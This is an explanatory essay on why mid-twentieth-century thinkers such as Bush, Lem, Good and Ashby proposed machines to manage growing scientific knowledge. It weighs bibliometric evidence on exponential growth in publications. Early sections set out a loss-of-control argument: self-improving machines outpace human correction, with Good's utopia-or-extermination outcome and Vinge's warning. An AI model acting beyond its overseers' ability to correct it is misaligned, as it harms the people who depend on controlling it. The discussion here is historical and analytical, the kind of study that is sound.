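# Why early thinkers wanted AI to manage the growth of knowledge, and whether people could control it

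## The argument in outline

People have long complained of information overload, the state in which more relevant material exists than they can read, check and use. In the middle of the twentieth century, several scientists and writers responded to the growth of science and the first electronic computers with a new proposal that machines should take over part of the work of managing knowledge, at first by finding it and eventually by producing it. Some of them also asked what would happen if machines became good at this. A machine that could do science could presumably also research how to build machines, so each generation might design a better one. People who had come to rely on such machines might then find that they could no longer direct them.

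As a chain, the argument runs like this:

1. Knowledge grows exponentially, that is, by a roughly constant percentage each year.
2. The human capacity to read it, and to carry research further, does not keep up.
3. Machines must therefore find, connect and eventually produce knowledge.
4. Machines good enough to do this can also improve machines.
5. People may then be unable to control them.

The words "therefore" and "then" make this argument look more like a proof than it is. Each step needs its own evidence, and a reader can accept some steps and reject others, as most contributors to the argument did.

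### Who the main writers were

Vannevar Bush, an American engineer, coordinated some six thousand scientists during the Second World War as director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development. In *As We May Think* (1945), he complained that researchers could no longer keep up with one another's findings. He proposed the memex, a desk that would store a person's whole library on microfilm and let the owner link any item to any other.

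Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. During the war, he and several colleagues were designing an anti-aircraft cannon. Bynum writes in *Norbert Wiener's Vision* that this work led to a new science of information feedback systems, which Wiener named cybernetics. By the end of the 1950s, he was warning audiences about machines that learn.

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1915–1990), who later funded much of the early research on interactive computing, was more optimistic. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he looked forward to a close partnership in which people would set the goals and make the judgements, and computers would do the routine work.

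The Polish writer Stanisław Lem, best known abroad for the novel *Solaris*, predicted an "information barrier" in his 1964 book of essays, *Summa Technologiae*. This is the point at which science runs out of people to absorb the information it produces.

I. J. Good (1916–2009) was a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park. He used the term "intelligence explosion" for the rapid growth of machine intelligence that would follow if machines designed better machines. Donald Michie (1923–2007), another Bletchley codebreaker, trained as a geneticist and became one of Britain's first AI researchers. He worried that machine reasoning would move outside what he called the human window, the range of reasoning that people can follow and check.

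Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer, wrote a generation later. His term "technological singularity" means the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which older ways of predicting events fail.

These seven thinkers had different professions and different problems in mind, and Lem wrote on the other side of the Iron Curtain from the rest. They were only loosely connected. Good cited Michie's work on learning programs, Vinge quoted Good at length, and Lem followed the cyberneticists closely. In Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* (2014), the journalist Lee Billings recalled finding that very few people at the 2007 Singularity Summit knew Lem's book, though it had covered the summit's subjects four decades earlier. A complete English translation of the book appeared only in 2013.

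### Data, information and knowledge

These writers all use "information" and "knowledge" loosely, sometimes interchangeably. An example from Licklider shows why the difference matters. In 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he considered work. At one point he needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against background noise, but no two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way. He spent several hours converting the results to a common form, and then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds.

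The readings in the six reports were data. A 12 in one report might describe quite different conditions from a 12 in another, so nobody could compare the readings directly. Once Licklider had put them on a common scale, they became information, and he could see from them how much speech listeners caught at a given level of noise. His knowledge was the conclusion he reached, which he understood, had grounds for, and could use in his next decision.

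Licklider reckoned that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, and that finding information took far longer than digesting it. He also admitted, with some embarrassment, that he often chose problems according to how much clerical work they would involve. He recorded only his own work, over two seasons, and knew the sample was inadequate. The record is still useful as a description of the bottleneck, because nearly everything that held him up was routine. Removing that bottleneck requires fast machines, but not necessarily very intelligent ones.

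The distinction also bears on the claim that knowledge grows exponentially. People can easily count journals, papers and scientists, but a count of papers measures stored information at best, and knowledge may grow much more slowly. Lem accepted this. He thought that discoveries made up only a fraction of the information science collects, and that their number was growing more slowly than the number of scientists.

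### Exponential growth and feedback

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in every period, so the amount added keeps rising with the amount already there. The handiest measure is the doubling time, T. A collection that starts with N₀ items will hold, after t years,

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

items. Lem put the doubling time of scientific journals at fifteen years, which works out at about 4.7 per cent a year. That sounds harmless. It means four times as many journals after thirty years, sixteen times as many after sixty, and about a thousand times as many after a century and a half.

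Even people who warn about exponential growth can miscalculate it. Lem counted around 100,000 journals in the early 1960s and expected a million by 2000 if the pace held. But at his rate of one doubling every 15 years, the total would have grown from 100,000 in 1964 to about 530,000 in 2000 and reached a million around 2014.

A reader who gets through 200 papers a year in a field that publishes 2,000 covers a tenth of it. If the field doubles every fifteen years and she keeps reading at the same rate, she covers a twentieth after fifteen years and a fortieth after thirty. Science as a whole may still keep up, because a profession can grow along with its literature, and the number of scientists was also rising exponentially. The argument that science as a whole will fall behind therefore needs the further claim that the supply of new scientists will run out. For this it draws on Lem's barrier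 and on the historian Derek de Solla Price's measurements of scientific growth.

Exponential growth seldom lasts. Lem compared it to the growth of a bacterial colony, which multiplies at a constant rate until its surroundings stop it. The curve then bends into an S. Anyone who extends an exponential curve into the future should explain what will slow the growth and when.

This sort of growth usually comes from positive feedback, in which the result of a process speeds up the process. Lem described such a loop in science, where more scientists produce more information, which takes still more scientists to handle, and they produce more in turn. Machines that design better machines would form another such loop. A loop does not guarantee runaway growth, because growth can slow down even as the loop continues if each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

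In the opposite arrangement, which engineers call "negative feedback", the result of a process is used to correct the process. A thermostat cuts the heating when a room gets too warm, and a driver who sees the car drifting towards the kerb steers back. Wiener (1960) had this in mind when he wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that "human action is a feedback action". People control a machine by watching what it does and correcting it, so a working brake is not enough unless the driver also sees the obstacle in time to use it.

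The worry about control involves two loops, a fast one for machines (or the process that improves them) and a slower one for people, who are limited by the pace of human attention.

### Finding an answer and choosing what to do

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a drug damages the kidneys. She asks a search program, which returns twelve papers. She reads them, discards four as badly done, and decides. The program may have missed something important, but its only part in her decision was to retrieve the papers.

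Suppose instead that a hospital gives a system the goal of finding out whether the drug is safe, along with a budget and access to an automated laboratory. The system decides which papers to rely on, chooses and orders an experiment, and uses the result to choose the next one. A person exercises judgement when stating the goal, and perhaps again at the end, but not in between.

Bush's memex belongs with the search program. The owner chooses which items to join into a trail, and the memex stores it. Bush was willing to give machines much more than filing, including formal logic and the manipulation of equations, wherever thought follows an established track. But he held that "for mature thought there is no mechanical substitute."

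Licklider divided the work differently but kept people in charge. In his partnership, people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while the computer tests models against data and plots the graphs. But he said only that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he conceded the distant future to machines working alone. He thought the interim might last ten years or five hundred, and would be the most creative period in human history.

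Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, raised an awkward case between advising and deciding, more or less as a joke. He imagined "oracles" that would offer political and economic suggestions, and he recommended housing them in impressive boxes so that people would take the suggestions seriously. Such an oracle only answers questions, but if everyone does what it recommends, it comes very close to deciding.

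A system can also choose its own steps without being especially clever. The learning machines that Wiener discussed played checkers. They compared past wins with past losses to adjust how much weight they gave each feature of a position, and after ten to twenty hours of playing and training they could beat the people who had programmed them. The programmers had set the goal of winning, but they could not foresee the machines' moves.

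### Where the chain comes apart

Information overload alone is no reason to expect an intelligence explosion. Bush, for example, believed that publication had outrun anyone's ability to use it and wanted machines to help, but he went no further. A medical librarian today could agree with his complaint and still consider the idea of machines redesigning themselves a fantasy.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, came close to treating information overload and an intelligence explosion as alternatives. He wrote that without superhuman minds, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

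The intelligence explosion also doesn't depend on information overload. The central step in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people at all such activities will surpass them at design. This reasoning holds however much literature there is. Three years earlier, Good had listed information retrieval, alongside medicine, among the pressing problems on which intelligent machines would make giant strides every month. He treated overload there as a problem that an explosion would solve. Overload gives people a motive to build such machines, but it is very little evidence that the machines would go on to improve themselves.

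Good distinguished useful machines from self-improving ones. In 1962 he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, leaving people with machines that are "merely fantastically useful for information retrieval" and similar work. These would still transform research, and they would translate languages and write music, most of it uninspired. He thought it more likely than not that no such ceiling exists, but he presented this as a bet.

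The claim that machines must take over holds only if people insist that knowledge keep growing at its old pace. They could instead leave some research undone. Lem considered this and disliked it, because nobody can tell in advance which neglected line of work would have proved valuable. That is a serious drawback, but a society could choose to accept it. The claim also treats several jobs as one. A machine that finds documents well may still be unable to produce a new result.

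Wiener's argument that people could lose control of machines does not depend on the machines improving themselves, so it would hold even if runaway machine intelligence were impossible. He argued that machines no more intelligent than people can still act much faster, so people's criticism comes too late to prevent the damage.

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, expected an explosion but left the question of control open. He thought the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. Vinge was gloomier, writing that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

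Lem fits neither camp. He took seriously the idea of an intelligence amplifier, a machine that multiplies mental power as an engine multiplies muscle power, and he reported that many cyberneticists expected such machines to surpass human scientists. He dismissed a revolt of the machines as an old satanic myth in a new form. Yet he also expected people to hand the regulation of factories, transport and medical treatment to devices that nobody understood, including their designers, and he warned of dangers that no one could yet imagine. Whether people would still be in control depends on what control means, since they might not know how to correct a machine even if it never rebelled.

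## How fast knowledge grows, and whether readers fall behind

People who complain that knowledge is growing too fast may mean that scientists publish more papers every year, that people know more every year, or that no specialist can read everything relevant to their work. Anyone with bibliographies covering many years can show the growth in papers. The other two claims are harder to establish, and writers on the subject have often treated a count of papers as if it proved them too.

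### What Price counted

Most of the early numbers come from Derek de Solla Price (1922–1983), a British physicist who became a historian of science. According to Hong Kong Baptist University, he agreed in 1947 to store a complete set of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* in his house. He stacked the volumes by decade and noticed that their number doubled about every fifteen years.

He then looked for better data. In *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, Price (1951) counted the entries in *Physics Abstracts*, a journal of summaries, from 1900 onwards, and the papers on determinants and matrices, a branch of algebra, from 1693 onwards. For long stretches both totals doubled about every eleven years. But from around 1880 mathematicians added roughly the same number of algebra papers each year, so that total grew linearly.

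Price's explanation was that a new field attracts more workers with each discovery, until the research front moves on and recruitment levels off. If he was right, science as a whole can grow exponentially while many of the individual fields in which readers work produce a steady, manageable stream of new research.

Exponential growth also misleads people living through it about when it began. If a literature doubles every T years, its total size is about 1.44 × T times the current year's output (1.44 is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). With a doubling time of eleven years, scientists working at today's pace could write everything ever published in about sixteen years. Most science is therefore always recent, and most scientists who ever lived are always alive. A reviewer of Price's work observed in The New York Review of Books that this has been true from the beginning, so the feeling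 that rapid growth has just started is not evidence that it has.

In *Science Since Babylon* (1961), Price counted journals and found that they too had multiplied exponentially, doubling every fifteen years. Infostory's *The Birth and Growth of Scientific Journals* (2013) reports this result alongside an older forecast by Fremont Rider, the librarian of Wesleyan University. Rider calculated in 1944 that American research libraries were doubling in size every sixteen years. At that rate, Yale would own some 200 million volumes by 2040, on over 6,000 miles of shelves, and would need more than 6,000 people just to catalogue new volumes.

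Price (1963), in *Little Science, Big Science*, gave the doubling time as 10 to 15 years. He called this a "fundamental law", and Pendlebury, in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, notes that he traced it back to the early eighteenth century. The range is wider than it looks:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth in 50 years | Growth in 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7.2% | 32 times | about 1 billion times |
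| 15 years | 4.7% | 10 times | about 1 million times |
| 20 years | 3.5% | 5.7 times | about 33,000 times |

Price liked to say that science grows tenfold every half century and had grown about a millionfold in three hundred years. Both figures assume that science doubles every fifteen years, since fifty years then contain 3.33 doublings, which make about a tenfold increase. In the same sentence he gave the annual growth as about 7 per cent, which would mean almost thirtyfold growth in fifty years, so quoting all of these numbers together mixes two different growth rates.

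### Journals founded and journals alive

Price's best-known graph has a more serious flaw. It climbs steadily from 1665, but Lehigh University's *Number of Journals* makes clear that it counts all the journals founded by each date, including those that had since folded.

Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, wrote of an "enormous infant mortality" in science. Most journals that had put out only an issue or two never published again. He suggested that growth of 7 per cent a year might combine a birth rate of 17 per cent with a death rate of 10 per cent.

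Those rates allow a rough correction. If the number of journals founded each year equals 17 per cent of the number active, and the number active grows by 7 per cent a year, then the total ever founded settles at 17/7, or about 2.4, times the number active. If 100,000 journals had been founded, about 41,000 would still be active.

In 1962 Charles Bourne's *The World's Technical Journal Literature* compared estimates as high as 100,000 journals with early results from a worldwide inventory at the Library of Congress, which pointed to 30,000 to 35,000. Bourne thought about 15,000 of them were significant, with around a million significant papers a year. Lem's figure of 100,000 journals was therefore probably about three times too high. Bourne admitted that he had settled some conflicts between sources by tossing a coin. Other experts' estimates of the world's annual output ranged from 790,000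 to 3.5 million papers.

The mistake of counting all journals ever founded, instead of those still alive, distorts the total more than the doubling time. As long as birth and death rates stay constant, both counts grow by the same percentage. If the rates change, however, the count of journals founded will hide it, because that count can never fall, even if journals are dying faster than people found them. This makes it a poor way to detect the slowdown Price expected.

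### The curve that was supposed to flatten

Price did not believe in his own exponential as a forecast. The introduction to *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, the enlarged edition of his 1963 book, puts the weight of his argument on the S-shaped curve, which mathematicians call logistic. In symbols,

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, r the early growth rate and m the date at which the quantity reaches half the ceiling. The growth rate at any moment is r × (1 − N/K). At a tenth of the ceiling, growth still runs at 90 per cent of its original rate, so the early part of an S looks almost exactly like an exponential.

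By 1965 Price thought the growth of science had begun to slow. He wrote that scientific manpower and literature in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had fallen increasingly behind their earlier growth trend since about 1950. He estimated that the passage from free growth to saturation takes about three doubling periods, whatever the ceiling. On a logistic curve, that covers the climb from about a quarter of the ceiling to three quarters. He therefore expected the transition to take 30 to 45 years, with a "virtual breakdown" of the old pattern somewhere between 1980 and 1995.

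Those years have passed, and Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Scientization of Science* that Price's plateau plainly has not arrived, since each year still brings significantly more articles in a growing number of journals. They are right about the world total but a little hard on Price, who also said in 1965 that developing countries could keep science growing at its usual rate worldwide while the leading countries stalled.

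Growth has slowed somewhat. A chart in Europhysics News (2014) shows that the number of papers in physics and engineering grew rapidly after the Second World War until about 1970, and has grown more slowly since. Fortunato (2018), in *Publication inflation makes work harder to find and compare*, put the growth in articles at 4 per cent a year. At that rate, the number of papers doubles in nearly 18 years and is about seven times as large after 50 years. Reference lists were also growing, by 1.8 per cent a year.

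Fortunato's figures also show that growth is still hard to measure. The Web of Science, a large database of publications, has fewer than 100,000 works for 1960 and more than 1.5 million for 2010. This is at least a fifteenfold rise, or about 5.6 per cent a year, well above 4 per cent. But Bourne estimated that a million significant papers a year were published in the early 1960s, ten times what the database holds for 1960, so part of the steeper rise is probably due to better coverage. A doubling time of 15 to 20 years is a reasonable summary of the modern evidence, and nobody has found a limit to the growth.

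### The Weinberg report

In the early 1960s Senator Hubert Humphrey was pressing for a single US Department of Science, arguing in part that scientific information was in disarray. President Kennedy's science adviser responded by appointing a panel under Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The panel produced the President's Science Advisory Committee report *Science, Government, and Information* (1963), usually called the Weinberg report.

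The panel worried more about how the size of the literature would affect science than about the size itself. It feared that research would break up into specialties that repeated one another's findings, or contradicted one another without anybody noticing. It cited a survey by *Biological Abstracts* suggesting that an average biologist could scan journals, titles or abstracts covering about 5,000 papers a year, though scanning a title conveys much less than reading the paper.

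Its figures for *Chemical Abstracts* show the price rising much faster than the number of summaries. The service published 54,000 summaries in 1930 and 165,000 in 1962. That is a doubling time of about twenty years, slower than Price's law, though the period included a depression and a world war. The annual price for an institution meanwhile rose from $12 to $500 for a college and $1,000 for a company.

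The burden also fell unevenly. A basic scientist who couldn't keep up with a neighbouring field could narrow her interests and might never notice the loss. An engineer designing a rocket couldn't do that, because the customer would not excuse a failure on the grounds that the relevant knowledge lay outside his field. Patent examiners had it worst. Wilds explained in *Information Retrieval* (1961) that they had to search every earlier patent in a class before they could call an invention new, so each patent they granted made the next search longer. Their overload could be measured as a backlog, and they were falling years behind.

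Yet the panel did not think that people should read everything. Some knowledge takes less effort to produce again than to find. Most scientists will calculate a square rather than look it up, though they will look up a melting point. In a rough mathematical model, a theorist gets the most done by spending half the working week on new results and half on digesting other people's work and communicating her own. The panel admitted that this was speculative, and that it had made little progress in deciding how much communication was enough.

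The panel's report relied mostly on people, and machines came well down its list of remedies. It said authors should write informative titles and refrain from unnecessary papers, and working scientists should staff specialised centres to sift and summarise the literature. Weinberg (1988), in *Science, Government and Information*, conceded that the panel had greatly underestimated computers, and that the centres it had counted on had dwindled from about 400 to 100 by 1980. Librarians resented the report, and he had heard that one of them ceremonially burned a copy.

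Weinberg also recalled that his draft's title had included the words "Information Crisis." The statistician John Tukey made him take them out. Tukey thought science would always have the problem, so "crisis" was the wrong word.

### Was there a crisis at all?

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and logician, questioned whether there was a crisis in the title of a paper the same year, "Is Information Retrieval Approaching a Crisis?" He also distrusted machines as a remedy. Manly (1964), in *Detailed Discussion of Bar-Hillel's "Theoretical Aspects of the Mechanization of Literature Searching"*, accused him of calling almost anything "impossible" or "unfeasible" if nobody could do it immediately, and saw no reason why machines should remain more expensive than human indexers. Manly turned out to be right about costs, but that doesn't settle whether there was a crisis.

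Price's own figures give the sceptic a good argument. He found that the number of scientists and the volume of literature both doubled every 10 to 15 years, so the profession as a whole could keep up. Each reader could cover a shrinking share of the literature, but this had been true since Newton's time, and science had still flourished.

In 1971 the librarian Henry Voos argued in *The Information Explosion; or, Redundancy Reduces the Charge!* that the explosion was one of paper. He showed that much of the literature was the same work published several times. In a sample of 84 government technical reports from 1952, 47 had already appeared elsewhere in whole or in part, and those 47 had led to 71 further publications. In his sample of American articles in *Chemical Abstracts*, 11 per cent of those from 1955 and 27 per cent of those from 1960 also existed as technical reports. He quoted colleagues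 who doubted that more publications meant more knowledge, and one who saw no evidence that the technical literature was growing exponentially.

The later counts refute that last doubt. The point about duplication holds, but duplication exaggerates growth only when its share of papers is rising. If a third of all papers have always been repeats, the total is half as big again as it should be but grows at the same rate. Voos's two samples hint at a rise in that share, but two samples five years apart are weak evidence.

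In 2015 the information scientist Staša Milojević published better evidence that the number of papers grows faster than knowledge does. She measured the range of ideas in physics, astronomy and biomedicine by counting the different phrases in batches of papers. Between 1900 and 2010 (from 1945 for biomedicine), the number of papers grew exponentially, while the range of ideas grew only linearly. Phrases are an imperfect measure of ideas, because a paper can settle an old question without using any new phrases, or relabel old work with several. Still, the finding fits Price's guess that really good science doubles only every twenty years. If all science doubles every fifteen years, then after sixty years there is sixteen times as much science but only eight times as much good science, so a reader has to get through twice as many papers to find each good one.

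Knowledge does grow, but the evidence that it grows exponentially is much weaker than the evidence that the number of papers does. The first premise of the argument should instead say that the number of papers people must search through grows exponentially, while the knowledge they are looking for probably grows more slowly.

### What one specialist can read

A 2010 study in the *British Medical Journal*, cited in Mind Matters' *The Hyper-Specialization of University Researchers* (2022), counted 113,976 papers on echocardiography, the use of ultrasound to examine the heart. A new specialist who scanned 5,000 titles and abstracts a year, the Weinberg panel's figure for biologists, would need almost 23 years to get through them all. Properly reading ten papers every working day would take about 45 years, and more papers would be published during that time.

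A sensible cardiologist would not try to read everything published. Price estimated that if the world had 30,000 active journals, about 175 of them would publish half of all papers and perhaps 70 to 80 per cent of the important ones. By tracing which papers cite which, he also found that research forms clusters of roughly a hundred authors who mostly build on one another's recent work, and one person can follow that many. If science grows by adding clusters rather than enlarging existing ones, a specialist can keep up by reading about the same amount for decades, even while the whole literature grows tenfold.

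This is how science has coped, and it explains why the predicted breakdown never quite comes. The drawback, which the Weinberg panel named, is that the remaining 20 to 30 per cent of important work is scattered through nearly 30,000 other journals. The cardiologist cannot know which of them holds the result that would change her mind, so she keeps up with her field but falls behind science as a whole. The strongest case for the second premise therefore concerns connections between specialties, which it is nobody's job to look for.

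In *In Truth, the Flood of Scientific Literature Is Only a Myth*, Eugene Garfield also criticized alarming figures about the size of the literature, because libraries keep listing countless dead periodicals as "extant" and not every serial is a journal. He had a commercial interest in a manageable core, having founded a business on indexing it, but the objection is sound, since dead periodicals don't add to what anyone has to read.

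All of these reassurances depend on the assumption that people write the papers. Price supposed in 1951 that the amount published in a year is proportional to the number of researchers, and rough calculations supported this for the years he checked. Language models weaken that relationship, because a researcher can now draft a paper in a fraction of the time it used to take. The extra work falls first on peer reviewers, the specialists who check a paper before a journal accepts it.

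Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who each submit one paper a year, and every paper needs three reviewers. Each researcher must then do three reviews a year. If the field doubles its output as fields did in the past, by recruiting another 1,000 people, there are twice as many reviewers too, and everyone still does three reviews. If the original 1,000 instead use language models to submit three papers each, everyone must do nine. Language models add papers without adding people to read them. Overworked reviewers can also hand their reviewing to a language model, and a paper could then enter the literature without anyone, including its author, having read it closely.

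## Lem's information barrier

Price expected the growth of science to level off. In *Summa Technologiae*, written in 1963, Stanisław Lem asked what would happen to a civilisation when it did. He coined the title of the fourth chapter, "Intelectronics", which Nautilus explains as part of his name for the path to advanced artificial intelligence. In the third chapter, he had wondered why astronomers see no trace of engineering by other civilisations. He thought many of them might have grown explosively for a while, run out of scientists and fallen silent, and he wanted to know whether the same would happen on Earth.

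### A channel that runs out of people

Any communication channel, such as a telephone line, can carry only so much information in a given time. Lem treated science as the channel through which a civilisation learns about the world. Each scientist can take in and pass on a limited amount, so the way to widen the channel is to recruit more scientists. But the recruits also make observations and raise new questions, so science soon needs more of them. This can continue only until there is no one left to recruit, a point Lem called the information barrier or the "megabyte bomb".

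He thought the shortage of scientists would show long before then. When Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, a considerable share of the world's physicists began studying them. By the 1960s an equally important discovery drew a fraction of one per cent, because physicists had so many more subjects to work on. Lem pictured scientists as a line of people advancing into an ever wider space. The gaps between neighbours stay the same as long as newcomers keep joining, but widen once newcomers stop coming.

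The harm would come late because technology lags behind theory, and Lem reckoned that the stock of unused discoveries would last about another hundred years. He worried most about energy, since a civilisation has to learn to use its next source before the old one runs out. If coal and oil had run out around 1900, he argued, people would probably have lacked the power to develop nuclear technology by 1950.

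Lem also did not think that planners could safely drop the less promising research. He compared science to a lottery with a million tickets, of which a thousand win. Whoever buys every ticket gets every prize, but someone who buys half of them may get nothing. But half the tickets, picked at random, would include about 500 winners, and the chance of getting none is below one in 10^300. The comparison works better if the winning tickets come in clumps. A government that economises on research tends to close whole fields, and it could then lose every discovery those fields would have produced.

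### Lem's numbers

Lem took his figures from Price and was careless with them. He forecast a million journals by 2000, assuming that their number doubled every fifteen years, but it would have had to double every eleven years to reach a million by then.

Lem also wrote that at the current pace everyone on Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years. But he put the doubling time for scientists at ten years, which gives a 32-fold increase in fifty. For that to include even the 3.3 billion people alive in 1964, about 100 million of them would already have had to be scientists. If the true share was one in a thousand, it would take a century for everyone to become a scientist, and longer if the population grew. Correcting the date doesn't affect his argument, since no profession can grow faster than the population forever. Lem expected growth to slow 30 to 70 years after he wrote, between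 the mid-1990s and the mid-2030s. Most of that period has passed, and growth has slowed only mildly.

His most interesting figures concern discoveries. He put their doubling time at thirty years, against ten for scientists. Discoveries per scientist then change by a factor of

2^(t/30) ÷ 2^(t/10) = 2^(−t/15)

after t years, which means that they halve every fifteen years.

| Years | Scientists | Discoveries | Discoveries per scientist |
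|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1/2 |
| 30 | 8 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 60 | 64 | 4 | 1/16 |

At these rates it takes eight times as many scientists to double the number of discoveries. Lem gave no source for the thirty-year figure and did not explain what he counted as a discovery, so his estimate was little more than a guess. Economists have since tried to measure how the number of discoveries grows with the number of scientists.

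### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, began with an equation that many economists use:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

If growth holds steady while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must be falling. The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That increase is just over four doublings, so if it took about 45 years, research productivity halved about every eleven years. It also fell in the other industries, products and firms covered in the paper. The blog Nintil notes that the economists Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States in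 2020 and also found that ideas were getting harder to find.

The eleven-year halving time can't be compared directly with Lem's fifteen, because the two measures differ. Lem divided the number of discoveries by the number of scientists, while Bloom and colleagues divide a percentage growth rate by the number of researchers. Lem's discoveries grow by a constant 2.3 per cent a year while his scientists double every ten years, so by the economists' measure his research productivity halves every ten years. That is remarkably close to the result for chips, given that Lem was guessing.

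Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an earlier version of the paper, asked why constant exponential growth should be the benchmark. Suppose ten researchers add ten discoveries a year to a stock of 100, which makes it grow by 10 per cent. Once the stock reaches 1,000, ten discoveries make it grow by only 1 per cent. By the economists' measure, research productivity has fallen by nine-tenths, though everyone is discovering as much as before. The measure is useful for explaining steady economic growth, but it makes scientists look less productive than they are. Lem's simpler ratio avoids this problem, although nobody has good data for calculating it.

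Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, challenged the finding itself. They tracked the patents of all American firms over 45 years. Using patents as a proxy for ideas, they measured separately how many ideas research produced and how much growth came from those ideas. On average, patents per unit of research input rose. Firms whose patenting grew faster also raised their output per worker faster, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. The growth that patents did not account for declined.

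A count of patents has the same weakness as a count of papers, since firms can take out more patents for smaller advances. Fort and colleagues partly answered this in an earlier version of their paper, which found little evidence of a long-run decline in high-quality patenting. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay for general readers, suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. If so, a country could keep hiring scientists, human or artificial, and still grow slowly, because the obstacle comes after the discovery. That would undermine Lem's claim that each scientist discovers less and less, but not his claim that the supply of scientists must run out.

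### Defeat, draw and win

Lem described what comes next as a game between civilisation and Nature, and sketched three possible outcomes.

A civilisation that loses stops trying to study everything and keeps only a few subjects. Different civilisations would drop different subjects and grow apart like species. Lem considered this a defeat because the sciences depend on one another, so holding back physics also harms medicine. A civilisation might protect itself against disturbances in its star and then succumb to an epidemic. The choices would also become harder to reverse over time, and the authorities might have to restrict births or people's choice of profession. Lem expected centuries of ups and downs rather than a collapse.

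In a draw, the civilisation shuts itself inside an artificial world. Lem called this "encystment", after the way some microbes seal themselves in a shell. Machines would hold back the excess information from outside, and people would produce a different kind of information inside. Astronomers elsewhere would see no sign of the civilisation, which could explain why we haven't found any others.

To win, a civilisation would need channels of unlimited capacity. Lem thought that building an army of artificial scientists, the obvious way to get them, would only postpone the crisis, because it continues the old strategy of adding researchers, whose number cannot grow for ever either. His figures allow a rough estimate of the delay. If the scientific workforce has to double every ten years, machines that do as much work as all human scientists would delay the crisis by ten years, and machines that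 do a thousand times as much would delay it by about a century.

Lem was perhaps too quick to dismiss a postponement as long as a century. His objection also applies to any other remedy with limited capacity. He nevertheless saw more hope in two other ideas. One was to build intelligence amplifiers that would soon surpass human scientists. The other, which he preferred, was to get theories from Nature without using a brain, human or electronic.

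### How a machine could outdo its designer

The idea of an intelligence amplifier came from W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) was less concerned with science than with social and economic problems, which he feared were getting out of hand in "a civilization beyond our understanding". He argued that it was no use waiting for a genius, because nobody has an IQ over 200. But a workman with a thousand horsepower has ten thousand times the power of his own muscles, and Ashby reasoned that a comparable machine would give a thinker an IQ of a million. Lem's figure was 10,000. Neither figure means much, because an IQ score ranks a person against other people, and someone who scores twice as high is not twice as intelligent.

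Ashby held that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from many possible ones, and that producing the possibilities is easy. For example, the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 signs, there are 50^13 strings of that length, or about 2^73, so it takes about 73 binary digits to specify this one. Each bounce of an air molecule, to the left or to the right, can stand for a binary digit. By his calculation, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce the equation in this form more than a hundred thousand times a second, but they produce false equations just as readily. He observed that a child who learns mathematics writes fewer equations, because she stops writing false ones.

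Ashby answered the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select by arguing that a small selection can bring about a much larger one. In his example, he needs a plumber and knows two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green takes one bit, a single either-or choice. His secretary then looks up Green's number among 50,000 others, a selection of 15.6 bits, since 2^15.6 is about 50,000. In the same way, a gardener who picks the right sieve does not have to pick out the stones.

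The extra selection must come from somewhere, in this case from whoever compiled the directory. Ashby freely admitted this in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, published the same year. The basic type of amplifier, he wrote, is the boy who can lift big weights because his father lifts them for him. His more useful example is a person who keeps a water bath at a constant temperature by hand. That person may have to turn the heat up or down 100 times a day, which makes 36,500 one-bit choices a year. If building a thermostat to do this takes 1,000 bits of selection, the builder gets back about 36 times that amount in a year. The additional selection comes from the water, whose temperature switches the heater on and off.

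A machine can therefore exceed its designer if the designer supplies only a test and the machine tries possibilities until one passes. Ashby had built a small device that worked this way, the homeostat, from four linked boxes with a needle on each. When the needles did not settle at the centre, the device tried random combinations of settings, from a stock of about 300,000, until the needles settled there. Ashby had not worked out beforehand which combinations would succeed.

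This works only if the designer can recognise a good answer without knowing how to find it. That is easy with needles, but in an economy, which was the case Ashby cared about, each failed trial would affect real people. He suggested searching in a model first, as astronomers had done with Neptune. They found it by calculation in a few months, whereas sweeping the sky with a telescope might have taken a lifetime.

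Random search can also take absurdly long. Ashby calculated that a machine testing a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years to find the best next two moves in a chess position with ten men on each side. But he mistakenly counted every man as moving at every turn. If one man moves at a time and each has six possible moves, there are 60 choices a turn and about 13 million ways for each side to make two moves, which the machine could test in 13 seconds.

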